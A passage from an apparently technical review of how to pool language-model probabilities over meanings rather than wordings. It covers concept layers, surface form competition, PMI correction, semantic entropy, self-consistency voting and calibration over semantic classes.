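So the concept these two words share gets only about 5%, although their combined probability is 64.2%. Even if the model gave "safety" a probability of 100%, the concept would get only 11.1%, because that probability would be split equally among nine concepts. One of the other eight is about rescue and salvation, and another is about lifelines and ropes.

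This makes the formula a poor way to rank concepts for a reader. "Safety" and "protection" share six concepts, each of which receives at least 5.03%, so the differences between them come from minor words. The leftover class gets 20.9%, about four times as much as concept 1450. If a word with a probability of only 6% belonged to just one concept, that concept would also rank above concept 1450. The formula puts words with many meanings at a disadvantage, much as surface form competition does to ideas with many wordings.

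The arithmetic is correct, and the weakness comes from splitting each word equally among its concepts regardless of the sentence. A concept layer could instead pick one concept for each word in context. For their training data, Zheng and Shani pick the concept that contains the most of the word's accepted synonyms, but this often ties, as it did for 33% of the training examples for the Llama models. It also tied for "safety" here, and concept 1450 won only because it had the lower number. For a frozen model, one could borrow the method of Eyal and colleagues and choose the concept whose word list overlaps most with the model's own top predictions. If that led to concept 1450 for both words, that concept's score would be at least 64.2%.

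### Opposites and other contrasts in one group

A group that contains both "mom" and "dad" can get a high score even when the model gives the two words equal probability. If each had a probability of .20 (an invented number), the group could score .40 and rank first. Whether this matters depends on the question. Grouping "good" with "bad" is worse, because the group's score doesn't show whether the model predicts praise or criticism.

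A person can easily find these errors by putting each member of a group into the sentence and checking whether the meaning changes in a way that matters for the task. An LLM judge can do the same check on a large scale, though with the inconsistency described above.

### Groups that are too broad or too narrow

If groups are too narrow, one idea still appears in several places on the list, so surface form competition continues. If they are too broad, the layer hides distinctions that the model made. Both can happen in the same vocabulary. Zheng and Shani chose a Dice limit of 0.15 partly because it was the lowest value they tried that gave the verb "light" two senses. At that limit, some of the verb's pools still mix setting fire to something with illuminating it.

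Changing the limit from 0.02 to 0.20 raises the number of concepts from 7,128 to 9,878. The linkage rule has a larger effect on their size. Single linkage is prone to chaining, and with a Dice limit of 0.05 it produced 17 concepts with 200 or more words, the largest with 411. Complete linkage produced none that large at the same limit.

Standard tests of word sense induction don't determine the right level either. Amrami and Goldberg gave their system the correct number of senses for each word, and its score rose by only about half a point, from 37.0. The score combines one measure that favours many small groups with another that favours a few large ones. Amrami and Goldberg also scored the Oxford dictionary's senses against the WordNet labels and got 66.4 out of 100, so even two professionally made dictionaries are far from full agreement. They suggest that a search engine user may only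 need to separate "dark" meaning black from "dark" meaning sad, in which case WordNet's finer distinctions wouldn't help.

### Words that split into several tokens

The formula uses the probability of one token, but many words consist of several. Eyal and colleagues leave such words out. This loses little in ordinary text, since the words they keep account for 92% of all word occurrences in Wikipedia, but it loses more when rare words matter. Zheng and Shani collected at most 25 occurrences of each word, which gives rare words nearly as much weight as common ones. In their training text for Llama, words that split into several tokens made up 76.5% of the occurrences.

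Conceptizer's vocabulary includes these longer words, but it links each one to its concepts only through its first token. The token "care" therefore counts towards the concepts of every listed word that begins with it, including "careening", "carefree" and "carelessness". It belongs to 45 concepts, 12 of which come only from longer words. One of the 12 contains "carelessness", "error" and "mistake", so a prediction of "care" adds to the score of a concept that means nearly the opposite. Similarly, the token "flour" belongs to a concept about blooming and bursting because it is also the start of "flourishes". Fragments such as "un-" and "re-" belong to more than 400 concepts each, compared with 7 for a typical token.

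The sign of this error is a concept that receives probability even though none of its words fit the sentence. To avoid it, a program would have to run the model additional times to calculate the probability of each whole word.

### Groups that encode stereotypes

A grouping can also make a prejudice look like a similarity in meaning. Iyer and colleagues warn that concepts may generalise too far and strengthen stereotypes, especially about groups of people, though they did not measure this. The bias can come from any of the sources. Zheng and Shani mention both their language models and WordNet as possible origins, and Shani and colleagues acknowledge that their method may preserve biases in the model it runs on.

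Suppose a layer fills the gap in "The ____ answered the phone" and groups "secretary" with "woman" because their vectors are close. The combined score then treats a job and a gender as the same idea. If the program shows only one word for each group, it might print "woman" when the model actually predicted "secretary". Keeping the original words and their probabilities next to each group would at least make the substitution visible.

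A fixed vocabulary is easier to check for this than groups that change with every sentence. A reviewer could search all 9,061 word lists for terms that refer to people and correct the bad ones before anyone uses them. A system like concept-BERT has no complete list to search, so a reviewer could only check samples of its output.

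## Scoring a concept from the probabilities of its words

Once a concept layer has grouped the words, it has to turn their probabilities into one score per group. It can add the probabilities or take the highest one, and the two rules can disagree about which idea comes first. Suppose a model gives these probabilities (again invented) for the gap in "I went to the parent teacher conference with my ____":

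| Group | Words | Sum | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| teacher | "teacher" .22 | .22 | .22 |
| mother | "mom" .20, "mother" .18 | .38 | .20 |

The remaining .40 is spread over, say, 80 other words with .005 each. Adding the probabilities of each concept's words ranks the mother concept first with .38, while taking only the highest probability ranks it second with .20.

The sum has a clear meaning. The gap holds only one word, so it can't contain both "mom" and "mother", and the model's probability that it contains one of them is exactly .38. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, define an answer free of surface form competition in this way, as the group $C$ with the largest total:

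$$\hat{C} = \arg\max_{C} \sum_{t \in C} p(t)$$

They add that one can compute this only by knowing every member of every group, which is rarely possible.

Adding the probabilities of a group's completions is valid only if no completion is the beginning of another. A left-to-right model's probability for the string "snow" already includes every continuation that starts with "snow", such as "snow on the roads", so adding the two would count the longer phrase twice.

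### What taking the highest does in concept-BERT

The probability part of concept-BERT's score is the highest probability of any word in the group. On its own, this rule would rank groups by their most probable words, which would produce BERT's own list with all but the most probable member of each group removed. Grouping would shorten the list without changing the order of the remaining words.

In this example, only the paraphrase counts could move the mother concept above "teacher". So the maximum doesn't undo surface form competition, although Shani and colleagues said they chose it for that purpose. It does work better than an average, which falls when a concept has a rare synonym. If the group also contained "mama" with a probability of .01, the average would fall to .13, while the maximum would stay at .20.

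### The case against adding

Summing word probabilities favours large groups, even when their words have nothing in common. If the clustering put all 80 leftover words into one group, that group would score .40 and rank above the mother concept. No word in it has a probability above .005, so scoring by the maximum would rank it last.

A wrong merge between probable words also distorts a sum more than a maximum. Joining "teacher" to the mother group would raise the group's sum to .60, but its maximum only to .22. Under the sum, a merged group always scores at least as high as either part, so the distance limit for merging also affects which concept ranks first. Given the doubts about concept-BERT's clustering, the maximum is a defensible choice.

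One compromise is to add only the probabilities above some minimum. With a minimum of .01, the group of 80 words would score 0 and the mother concept would keep its .38. But this wouldn't prevent the damage from merging "teacher" with "mother". Shani and colleagues report no comparison between the maximum and a sum, so it is unclear which would have given better rankings on their sentences.

### Dividing by a generic probability

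Holtzman and colleagues proposed a correction that needs no groups. They call it domain conditional pointwise mutual information, and it compares an answer's probability after the question with its probability after a generic prompt for the same kind of task:

$$\text{PMI}_{\text{DC}}(x, y) = \log \frac{P(y \mid x)}{P(y \mid x_{\text{domain}})}$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y$ is an answer and $x_{\text{domain}}$ is the generic prompt. For CommonsenseQA, a set of questions about everyday situations, the generic prompt is "? the answer is:". Suppose, with invented numbers, that "Puddle" has a probability of .004 after the question about submerging oneself in water and .0004 after the generic prompt, while "Whirlpool bath" has probabilities of .001 and .00001. "Puddle" is the more probable answer after the question, but the correction picks "Whirlpool bath" because it is 100 times as probable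 after the question as after the generic prompt, compared with 10 times for "Puddle".

This corrects for the rarity of a wording, which is not quite the same as correcting for competition from synonyms, since a rare technical term with no synonyms would get the same boost. Wiegreffe and colleagues also point out that the correction introduces a bias against answers that suit many questions. Such answers have a high generic probability, so their scores fall even when they are right.

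Holtzman and colleagues tested the correction in 2021 on GPT-3 and its predecessor GPT-2, without giving the models any solved examples. The correction was best or tied for best on 10 of 16 test sets for the largest GPT-3 model, and on a larger share for every other model. It raised the largest model's accuracy from 33.2% to 58.0% on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, but lowered it from 73.5% to 63.3% on ARC-Easy, which also contains school science questions. They suggest that many right answers in ARC-Easy are stock phrases, so a high generic probability is a useful clue, and dividing by it removes that clue.

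Another experiment reversed the questions in COPA, a test about causes and effects, to remove the competition between wordings altogether. In the original form, GPT-3 has to complete "The bar closed because" with "it was crowded" or "it was 3 AM". It gives "it was crowded" the higher probability, even though closing time is the better explanation. Changing "3 AM" to "3:30AM" lowers that option's log probability from about −16 to about −20, which makes it about 55 times less likely if these are natural logarithms. In the reversed form, the program compares how likely "the bar closed" is after "It was 3 AM so" and after "It was crowded so". Because it scores the same words each time, no wording of the answer can take probability from another. The log probability is about −12 for both ways of giving the time, and the right answer scores higher.

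This example is convincing, but the overall results are less so. Holtzman and colleagues conclude that competition is the main reason plain probabilities do worse than their correction. If so, reversing the questions should make plain scoring more accurate, but it did so for only four of the eight models. Accuracy stayed the same for one model and fell for the other three. For the largest model, it fell from 85.2% to 83.6%, while the correction reached 89.2% on the original questions. The reversed sentences are probably less natural, which may hide some of the benefit, but the correction may also work for reasons unrelated to synonyms.

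Later work also scores the question instead of the answer. *What Makes the Preferred Thinking Direction for LLMs in Multiple-choice Questions?* (2025) illustrates this with the question "Who barks?" and the options "dog" and "cat". If a model gives "dog" .3, "puppy" .3 and "cat" .4, "cat" scores highest because "puppy" isn't an option and its probability doesn't count towards "dog". Comparing the probability of the question given "dog" with its probability given "cat" makes "puppy" irrelevant. Adding the probabilities of "dog" and "puppy" would also solve the problem here, since their total of .6 is higher than the .4 for "cat".

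### When competition can change an answer

Wiegreffe and colleagues approached the question differently, by working out when competition from unlisted wordings could make any difference. Let $L$ be the list of options, $\hat{y}$ the most probable option and $y_2$ the next. Competition can't change the choice if the probability outside the list is smaller than the gap between these two:

$$1 - \sum_{\ell \in L} p(\ell) < p(\hat{y}) - p(y_2)$$

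Suppose "whirlpool bath" has a probability of .55 and "puddle" .35, which leaves .10 for everything else. Even if all of that .10 belonged to other words for "puddle", the puddle concept would total only .45, so we can choose "whirlpool bath" without knowing what the other words are.

Suppose a program had to choose between "teacher" and "mom" in the earlier example. The probability outside these two options is .58 and the gap between them is only .02, so competition could change the choice. It does, because "mother" accounts for .18 of the .58, and adding that to "mom" puts it ahead of "teacher". An answer that meets the condition is safe, but competition doesn't always change an answer that fails it. If the .58 had all belonged to unrelated words, the choice would have stayed the same.

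The same reasoning applies to pooled scores. The mother concept leads "teacher" by .16, but .40 of the probability is in neither group. If the layer had missed other words for "teacher" with a combined probability of .17, the wrong concept would have ranked first. So adding probabilities compares concepts fairly only when the groups are about equally complete, or when the lead is larger than the probability outside them.

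### Moving probability onto the options

A simple way to meet this condition is to show the model the options. Wiegreffe and colleagues tested this on CommonsenseQA, OpenBookQA and MMLU, a set of exam questions on 57 subjects. They used six models, three trained only to predict the next token and three trained further, for example to follow instructions. One version of the prompt contained only the question, and another also listed the options in a sentence. A third labeled each option with a letter, and for this version they scored only the letters. The prompts also included up to eight solved examples.

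With one solved example and no options shown, the models gave the MMLU options a combined probability of 2.5% to 4.9% on average. Showing lettered options raised this to between 97.6% and 99.9%. The share of questions for which competition could not have mattered rose from less than 4% to at least 78% for every model, and to 100% for text-davinci-003.

Accuracy did not always improve. The table shows the percentage of MMLU questions that each model answered correctly when given one solved example, with and without Holtzman and colleagues' correction. Guessing would give 25%.

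| Model | Question only | Question only, corrected | Lettered options | Lettered options, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 30B | 33.9 | 34.7 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| GPT-3 curie | 34.2 | 36.9 | 26.4 | 29.7 |
| GPT-3 davinci | 38.5 | 41.8 | 41.2 | 28.8 |
| davinci-instruct-beta | 38.1 | 42.1 | 40.1 | 30.1 |
| FLAN-T5 XXL | 34.2 | 39.9 | 54.3 | 38.3 |
| text-davinci-003 | 47.5 | 51.9 | 65.3 | 52.9 |

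FLAN-T5 and text-davinci-003, both instruction-tuned, did much better when shown the options. OPT and curie, which had only learned to predict the next token, did worse when shown them. On CommonsenseQA, OPT's accuracy fell from 57.4% to 18.4%, slightly below the 20% expected from guessing, even though it now put almost all of its probability on the options.

Accuracy depends on how the model divides probability among the options, not on how much they receive in total. When Wiegreffe and colleagues left out both the solved examples and the question, listing the MMLU options raised their combined probability from 0% to 67% on average. Adding the question raised their combined probability by only another 3 points, but raised accuracy by about 12 points.

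This isn't direct evidence against pooling, because showing the options changes the prompt, whereas a concept layer adds up probabilities the model has already produced. But it does mean that reducing competition and improving accuracy are separate results, and researchers can't infer one from the other.

When the prompt contained only the question, the correction raised accuracy for every model in the table, by 0.8 to 5.7 points. When the prompt also listed lettered options, the correction lowered accuracy by 10 to 16 points for four of the six models. Letters have no synonyms, so there was no such competition to correct. Wiegreffe and colleagues therefore recommend leaving out the options and applying the correction for models trained only on next-token prediction. For instruction-tuned models, they recommend lettered options and no correction.

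### Tests on later models

Those six models are old, and there may be even less probability to recover in later instruction-tuned models. *Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models* (2024) measured how much probability fell outside the valid answers in simple scenarios such as dice rolls and coin flips. For Mistral-Large-Instruct-2411, the averages ranged from 0.6% to 12.4%. Some of that probability belonged to other wordings of a valid answer, such as "five" instead of "5". With so little probability outside the valid answers, competition between wordings could change the model's choice only when the top answers were already fairly close.

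An answer's wording still affects its score when a program scores the full text. In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026) trained English and Spanish models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on the same texts in translation. The models should therefore have had the same knowledge, but the English ones scored higher on most tests. The researchers then had another language model write up to five paraphrases of every option, and scored each option by its most probable wording. On MMLU, this reduced the gap between the 8-billion-parameter models from 3.4 points to 0.4. They report similar effects in open models with 70 and 120 billion parameters.

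Holtzman and colleagues' correction didn't solve this problem. On ARC-Easy, it only narrowed the gap between two of the smallest models from 5.3 points to 4.4, and lowered the English model's accuracy from 71.6% to 61.2%. This is consistent with the correction's poor result on ARC-Easy in 2021.

Janeiro and colleagues chose the maximum because they wanted to know whether a model has a fact in any form. In their view, a sum or an average would test whether the model gives high probability to every wording. This objection is fair for an average, but a single wording can make a sum high. A more practical problem is that options can have different numbers of paraphrases after the program removes duplicates, so a sum would favour the options with more.

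Their results also show that rewording only the right answer is misleading. When they replaced just the correct option with its most probable paraphrase, accuracy on ARC-Easy rose by about 8 points for the smallest models. But choosing the best of several wordings for one option gives it an advantage over the others. When they did the same for every option, the English models' scores changed by between −3 and +2 points, depending on the test. On ARC-Easy, the smallest English model lost 1.7 points because the wrong options gained more probability than the right ones. Some wrong options had apparently been easy to reject only because they were awkwardly worded.

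Pooling could also lower accuracy, since wrong ideas with many wordings also gain probability. Removing surface form competition should make the ranking reflect the model's preferences between ideas more closely, which can lower accuracy if those preferences are wrong.

Researchers still use the 2021 correction in some tests of models without instruction tuning. *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) applied it to CommonsenseQA, OpenBookQA and ARC-Challenge, a harder version of ARC-Easy. But the evidence for it is weaker for larger models. In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026), Qian, Samuel and colleagues compared scoring methods by how well they track a model's progress during training. One of their measures was how clearly the best model stood out from random guessing. On this measure, the correction won 66% of its comparisons among models with 2 billion parameters,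 but only 17% among three models with 7 to 9 billion. Dividing an answer's log probability by its number of characters was the better choice overall. Qian and colleagues call the difference between model sizes suggestive because they tested so few larger models. Their measures also concern how useful a test score is, rather than how accurate a single answer is.

The choice of scoring rule can change individual answers. In *Consistency Without Alignment* (2026), three rules gave the same answer only 58.0% and 63.4% of the time. The study's main rule was a correction of the same kind, chosen in advance rather than because it gave the best results.

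### When pooling should help

These experiments show the model the options, divide by a generic probability or take the best paraphrase. None of them tests a concept layer that adds up the probabilities of words with the same meaning. The case for pooling these probabilities is therefore based mainly on arithmetic, which can at least show where a benefit could arise.

Pooling can change which idea ranks first only if the model has split an idea's probability among several wordings and the leading rival's advantage is smaller than the probability the other wordings add. This change is most likely when the model fills an open gap, as BERT does in the parent-teacher sentence, or answers in its own words. It is unlikely when an instruction-tuned model picks a letter, or when one wording has nearly all the probability.

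Summing the probabilities in a group also makes sense only if its words mean the same thing. In the example, .38 is a better score than .20 for the mother concept because "mom" and "mother" are synonyms there. If a layer can't reliably separate synonyms from words that are only related, taking the maximum is safer, although "teacher" will still rank first.

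## Grouping whole answers when a model returns only text

Many commercial services return only text, so a program can't add up the probabilities of words with the same meaning. It can still estimate a concept's score by sending the model the same question several times, grouping the answers by meaning and counting the answers in each group. This also works for answers of any length, whereas concept-BERT can only group single tokens.

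### Sampling and counting

The sorting step needs a rule that assigns each answer to exactly one class of meaning. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, call such a rule a collapsing function. It takes the question into account as well as the answer, so the same word can fall into different classes for different questions. If $B_x(z)$ is the class of answer $z$ to question $x$, the probability of class $k$ is:

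$$\pi_x(k) = \sum_{z:\,B_x(z)=k} p(z \mid x)$$

The sum over wordings from the previous section extends to whole answers. The share of sampled answers that fall into class $k$ estimates this sum without access to $p(z \mid x)$.

Suppose we ask a model ten times to name one thing to take to the beach, and it answers "towel" four times, "sunscreen" three times, "sun cream" twice and "umbrella" once. The most common string is "towel". But if the collapsing function puts "sunscreen" and "sun cream" in one class, that class has five answers and becomes the most common concept.

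Grouping also makes the model look less uncertain. Entropy measures how widely the answers spread over the possibilities. It is 0 bits if all the answers are the same and 1 bit if two answers are equally common. For the strings and then the classes, it is:

$$H_{\text{strings}} = -(0.4\log_2 0.4 + 0.3\log_2 0.3 + 0.2\log_2 0.2 + 0.1\log_2 0.1) \approx 1.85$$

$$H_{\text{classes}} = -(0.5\log_2 0.5 + 0.4\log_2 0.4 + 0.1\log_2 0.1) \approx 1.36$$

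The difference of 0.49 bits was only uncertainty about whether to write "sunscreen" or "sun cream".

The counts reflect the model's probabilities only if the program samples at a temperature of 1. Temperature divides every token's score before the softmax, and values below 1 move probability towards the most likely tokens. This can make surface form competition worse. If the shares above were the model's true probabilities and each answer were a single token, a temperature of 0.5 would square the probabilities and rescale them to add up to 1. "Towel" would then have .53 and the two words for sunscreen a combined .43, so "towel" would lead even after grouping.

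### Two-way entailment

A synonym list could match "sunscreen" with "sun cream", but it can't compare whole sentences. In *Semantic Uncertainty*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) treat two answers as equivalent if each entails the other, meaning a reader could infer either from the other. "The capital of France is Paris" and "Paris is the capital of France" meet this test. The word "Paris" alone isn't a statement, so they attach the question to each answer before comparing them.

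The test has to work in both directions because a precise answer usually entails a vaguer one. "It launched on 1 October 1998" entails "it launched in 1998", but not the other way round, so the two go into separate groups.

A fairly small language model, DeBERTa-large, compares answers in pairs and predicts whether one entails the other, contradicts it or does neither. The program compares each new answer with one member of each existing group and starts a new group if none matches. Kuhn and colleagues checked the program against 300 answers they had labelled by hand. It was 92.7% accurate on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and 95.5% accurate on CoQA, which asks questions about a passage.

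### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy is the entropy of the groups. For a question $x$ and groups of meaning $c$, it is:

$$\text{SE}(x) = -\sum_c p(c \mid x)\,\log p(c \mid x), \qquad p(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} p(s \mid x)$$

Kuhn and colleagues illustrate semantic entropy with the question "What is the capital of France?" If a model gives "Paris" a probability of .5, "Rome" .4 and "London" .1, the entropy is 0.94 with natural logarithms. If the second answer is "It's Paris" instead of "Rome", the entropy of the strings is still 0.94, but the semantic entropy falls to 0.33.

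This version needs the probability of each sampled answer. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) added a discrete version for models that return only text. It replaces $p(c \mid x)$ with the share of answers in each group, as in the beach example.

The two papers also estimate the entropy from samples differently. As printed, the 2023 formula averages $-\log p(c \mid x)$ over the groups with equal weight, which would give 1.20 for the two groups in the Paris example. The 2024 formula weights each group by its probability and gives the expected 0.33.

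### What semantic entropy detects

Farquhar and colleagues used semantic entropy to find confabulations, which they define as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, when they repeatedly asked a model the same question about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, it sometimes gave the right protein variant and sometimes a wrong one.

The experiments covered six models and five sets of questions, with ten sampled answers per question. The main measure was the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would give 0.5. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy without grouping and 0.698 for asking the model whether its answer was true. The discrete version of semantic entropy performed about as well as the full one.

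The comparison with ungrouped entropy is good evidence that grouping answers by meaning is useful, but only for deciding when to distrust an answer. The tested answer was sampled separately, at a temperature of 0.1, rather than taken from the largest group, so these results don't show that choosing the largest group gives better answers.

Semantic entropy also can't detect an error the model makes every time. A model that has learned a common misconception may give the same wrong answer ten times, and the entropy will be 0. Farquhar and colleagues say their method doesn't cover such cases.

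### Voting on final answers

The evidence that counting can improve the answers themselves comes mostly from problems that require reasoning. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, had models write out their reasoning before the final answer, a technique known as chain-of-thought prompting. They sampled 40 solutions to each problem and chose the most common final answer. In the notation of *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), with sampled solutions $y^1, \dots, y^N$, this is:

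$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left(\text{Extract}(y^k) = a\right)$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Extract is the collapsing function. It keeps only the final answer, so two solutions that reach 18 by different routes count as the same. Without this step there would be few matches to count, because the 40 solutions would probably all be worded differently.

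Google's PaLM-540B scored 56.5% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, when it wrote one solution per problem and always took the most probable token. Voting raised its accuracy to 74.4%. The much weaker UL2-20B improved only from 4.1% to 7.3%. On a task of joining the last letters of four words, UL2-20B scored 0% with and without voting; a vote can't select an answer that the model hardly ever gives.

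Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each solution by its probability instead of counting every solution equally. These are the results for PaLM-540B on GSM8K:

| How the final answers are combined | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Count of solutions | 74.4% |
| Sum of length-adjusted probabilities | 74.1% |
| Sum of unadjusted probabilities | 59.9% |
| Mean of length-adjusted probabilities | 22.1% |

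PaLM gave its solutions similar probabilities after adjustment for length, so summing the probabilities for each answer was almost the same as counting how often it occurred. A program that sees only text could therefore do just as well on this test. Averaging the probabilities did badly because it ignores how often an answer occurs, so an answer that appears once can beat one that appears 30 times.

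*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that a vote can find the right answer even if the model reaches it only 30% of the time, provided that the wrong answers differ from each other. It also says that accuracy rises steadily with the number of samples, with diminishing returns after about 40. Accuracy can't rise this way on every question. If one wrong answer comes up 35% of the time and the right one 30%, extra samples make the vote more likely to pick the wrong one.

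Surface form competition can cause the same failure if the collapsing function treats two wordings of the right answer as different. This is rarely a problem for numbers, but for commonsense questions Wang and colleagues compared the full text of the final answer. They noted that voting could extend to open-ended text with a good test of whether two answers agree. Two-way entailment is one candidate for that test.

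### Whether a share of the answers is a reliable probability

In the beach example, sunscreen's share of 50% shows how often the model gives that answer. It doesn't follow that the answer is right half the time. A model is calibrated if the two figures match over many questions. Nakkiran and colleagues apply this idea to classes of meaning. The model's semantic confidence is the share of its most common class, $k^*$, and its prediction counts as correct if that class contains the true answer $y$. The model is calibrated if, for every level of confidence $q$:

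$$\Pr\left[\,B_x(y) = k^* \;\middle|\; \pi_x(k^*) = q\,\right] = q$$

For example, among questions on which a calibrated model's confidence is 70%, its most common answer is right 70% of the time. Whether a model is calibrated depends on the collapsing function. If the function put every answer into one class, any model would be perfectly calibrated.

Models learn to predict tokens rather than meanings, so it isn't obvious why they should be calibrated in this sense. Nakkiran and colleagues suggest they are because poor calibration would leave an easy improvement unused. For example, a model that is 70% confident on a group of questions but right on only 60% of them could reduce its training loss, the penalty that training tries to minimise, by lowering the probability of every wording in its top class. If there were only two classes, correcting the confidence to 60% would cut the average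 penalty for choosing between them from about 0.696 to 0.673.

Making this correction means changing the probabilities from the first token onwards. The model therefore needs an estimate of which class its answer will fall into before it starts writing. This leads to two conditions for calibration:

- The model's training must use the standard loss for next-token prediction.
- The model must be able to predict, from the question alone, how its own answers will divide among the classes. It doesn't have to know which answer is right.

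The questions should also resemble the training data. Nakkiran and colleagues wouldn't expect calibration on TruthfulQA, for example, because it collects common misconceptions. They prove that a perfectly calibrated model is one that can't be improved in this way. They prove only weaker versions of the argument's other steps, which concern what real models learn.

They tested the predictions in more than 650 experiments on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, mostly from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families. The questions came from two sets of maths problems and two of factual questions, with up to 10,000 per set. They sampled 50 answers to each question at a temperature of 1. The models answered in a word or short phrase, in a full sentence or, for maths only, after written reasoning.

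The collapsing function depended on the kind of answer. Simple text rules extracted short maths answers. Another language model, Qwen3-14B, reduced full-sentence answers to a short form. For factual questions, it also checked whether two short answers, such as "Seattle" and "Seattle, WA", meant the same thing.

Almost all the base models, which had learned only to predict the next token, were well calibrated when they answered directly, including models with fewer than a billion parameters. Their calibration was similar whether they answered in a phrase or a sentence, which suggests that the collapsing function removed most of the variation in wording.

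Reasoning before answering made calibration worse on the maths problems. Calibration error is roughly the average gap between confidence and accuracy. On OpenMathInstruct-2, which contains mostly competition-style problems, the Qwen3 base models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters had calibration errors between .017 and .031 when they answered directly, and between .20 and .23 when they reasoned first.

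In these cases the base models were underconfident. On GSM8K, the most common answer was almost always right but often had only a modest share of the 50 samples. The theory explains this, since a model that needs to work through a problem can't predict beforehand which answer it will reach. The result also suggests that voting can be more accurate than the winning answer's share implies.

To test this explanation more directly, Nakkiran and colleagues trained small add-ons for five Qwen2.5 base models to predict the distribution of each model's final answers from the question alone, for all three answer styles on GSM8K. Where the add-on predicted the distribution well, the original model was well calibrated. The add-ons did worst on answers given after reasoning and on the smallest model's full-sentence answers. This supports the explanation, although it is a correlation across 15 cases on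 one set of questions.

Instruction tuning, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant, often made models overconfident. In a comparison of three versions of Mistral-7B, the base model and one trained on example conversations were better calibrated than one also trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches a model to favour the answers people prefer. DPO doesn't use the standard next-token loss, so the theory doesn't predict that a model will be calibrated after it.

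The November 2025 abstract attributes the loss of calibration to "RL instruction-tuning" (RL is reinforcement learning). In the abstract for the 2026 ICLR conference, Nakkiran and colleagues attribute it to "instruction-tuning procedures" in general. The Mistral comparison supports a narrower claim, because the version trained only on example conversations stayed fairly well calibrated.

This matters for a concept layer because the models that return only text are usually instruction-tuned. Counting their answers may still rank the concepts sensibly, but a concept with 90% of the answers may be right much less than 90% of the time. Lamb et al. (2025), in *Semantic-Level Confidence Calibration of Language Models via Temperature Scaling*, found that choosing a suitable temperature improves calibration over meanings without changing the model. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026)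 instead trains the model with a reward that combines correctness with agreement among its sampled answers, so the model is no longer frozen.

### Wrong verdicts about meaning

Errors in grouping affect both the counts and the entropy. In one case from Farquhar and colleagues, a model was asked when the British broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some sampled answers gave 1 October 1998 and others only 1998. Two-way entailment put them into separate groups, so the method wrongly flagged the answer as a confabulation. Without grouping, the entropy was low and the answer was not flagged.

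A looser rule could avoid this error. For short factual claims, Farquhar and colleagues accepted two answers as equivalent if at least one entailed the other and neither contradicted the other. But under this rule, the groups can depend on the order of the answers. Suppose a model is asked several times where someone was born and answers "France", "Paris" and "Lyon". If "France" comes first, the other two match it, so all three form one group. If "Paris" comes first, "France" joins its group but "Lyon" doesn't.

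A small error rate can also add up over many comparisons. If ten answers all mean the same thing, the program needs at least nine comparisons to put them in one group. If errors were independent and occurred at the 7.3% rate that Kuhn and colleagues found on TriviaQA, about half of such sets would contain a mistake. In practice, errors probably concentrate in difficult cases like the BSkyB dates, so fewer sets would contain one.

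Some methods turn each answer into a vector instead of deciding whether two answers are the same. They measure how widely the vectors spread, using numbers called eigenvalues, so two answers that partly agree can count as close without sharing a group. However, *Eigenvalue Calibration for Semantic Embeddings of Large Language Models* (Gruber, Walha and colleagues, 2026) points out that the usual calibration results for class probabilities don't transfer directly to eigenvalues, and proposes a separate framework. These methods also don't produce a list of concepts that a person could read.

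### Long answers with several claims

Two long answers can agree on some points and differ on others, so neither "same" nor "different" describes them well. Farquhar and colleagues faced this problem with 21 short biographies that GPT-4 had written. Generating each sentence again didn't help, because one version might describe the person's family and the next their profession.

They therefore had a language model split the biographies into 150 claims, 45 of which were false, and write six questions that each claim might answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three times, and the program calculated the semantic entropy of these answers together with the original claim. Each claim's score was its average entropy over the six questions. These scores detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether the claims were likely to be true. The main source of errors was questions that missed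 the point of the claim.

*SelfCheck-Eval* includes a method that takes less compute and leaves the answers whole. It counts the words in all the sampled answers and adds up the shares of words with very similar word2vec vectors. A claim looks doubtful if its words are rare in the other answers. The method needs no entailment model, but it could easily miss a contradiction, because "she was born in Paris" and "she was not born in Paris" contain almost the same words.

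Calibration is also harder to establish for long answers. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) notes that earlier evidence for calibration over meanings covered only short answers to simple questions. It compares models from five providers on long scientific answers and concludes that confidence based on meaning is better calibrated than confidence based on tokens.

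### How many samples to draw

With few samples, chance can decide which concept comes first. Suppose the true probabilities in the beach example are .5 for sunscreen, .4 for towel and .1 for umbrella. Sunscreen then comes out strictly ahead of towel only about 56% of the time with ten samples, about 75% with 50 and about 93% with 200. Two runs on the same question can therefore produce different top concepts, so any test with altered questions has to allow for this variation.

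Small samples also miss rare meanings. A concept with a probability of .05 has about a 60% chance of not appearing in ten answers. And the entropy of ten answers can't exceed 3.32 bits, even if the model has a hundred equally likely answers, whose true entropy is 6.64 bits.

The number of samples needed depends on the purpose. Kuhn and colleagues found that fewer than 20 are often enough to judge uncertainty. It takes many more to tell which of two concepts is more probable when their probabilities are similar, though that similarity may also make a mistake matter less.

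Generating ten answers takes about ten times as much compute as generating one, although a program can request them all at once. Comparing them usually takes much less, because the entailment model is small. In the worst case, when every answer has a different meaning, ten answers need 45 comparisons and 50 need 1,225. Long texts take far more compute. The biography method requires 18 new answers for each claim, or 2,700 for all 150, in addition to the calls to split the text and write the questions.

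When only the top concept matters, a program can draw fewer answers by sampling them one at a time. If the planned total is ten, it can stop once six answers belong to the same concept, because the remaining answers can't change which concept is most common.

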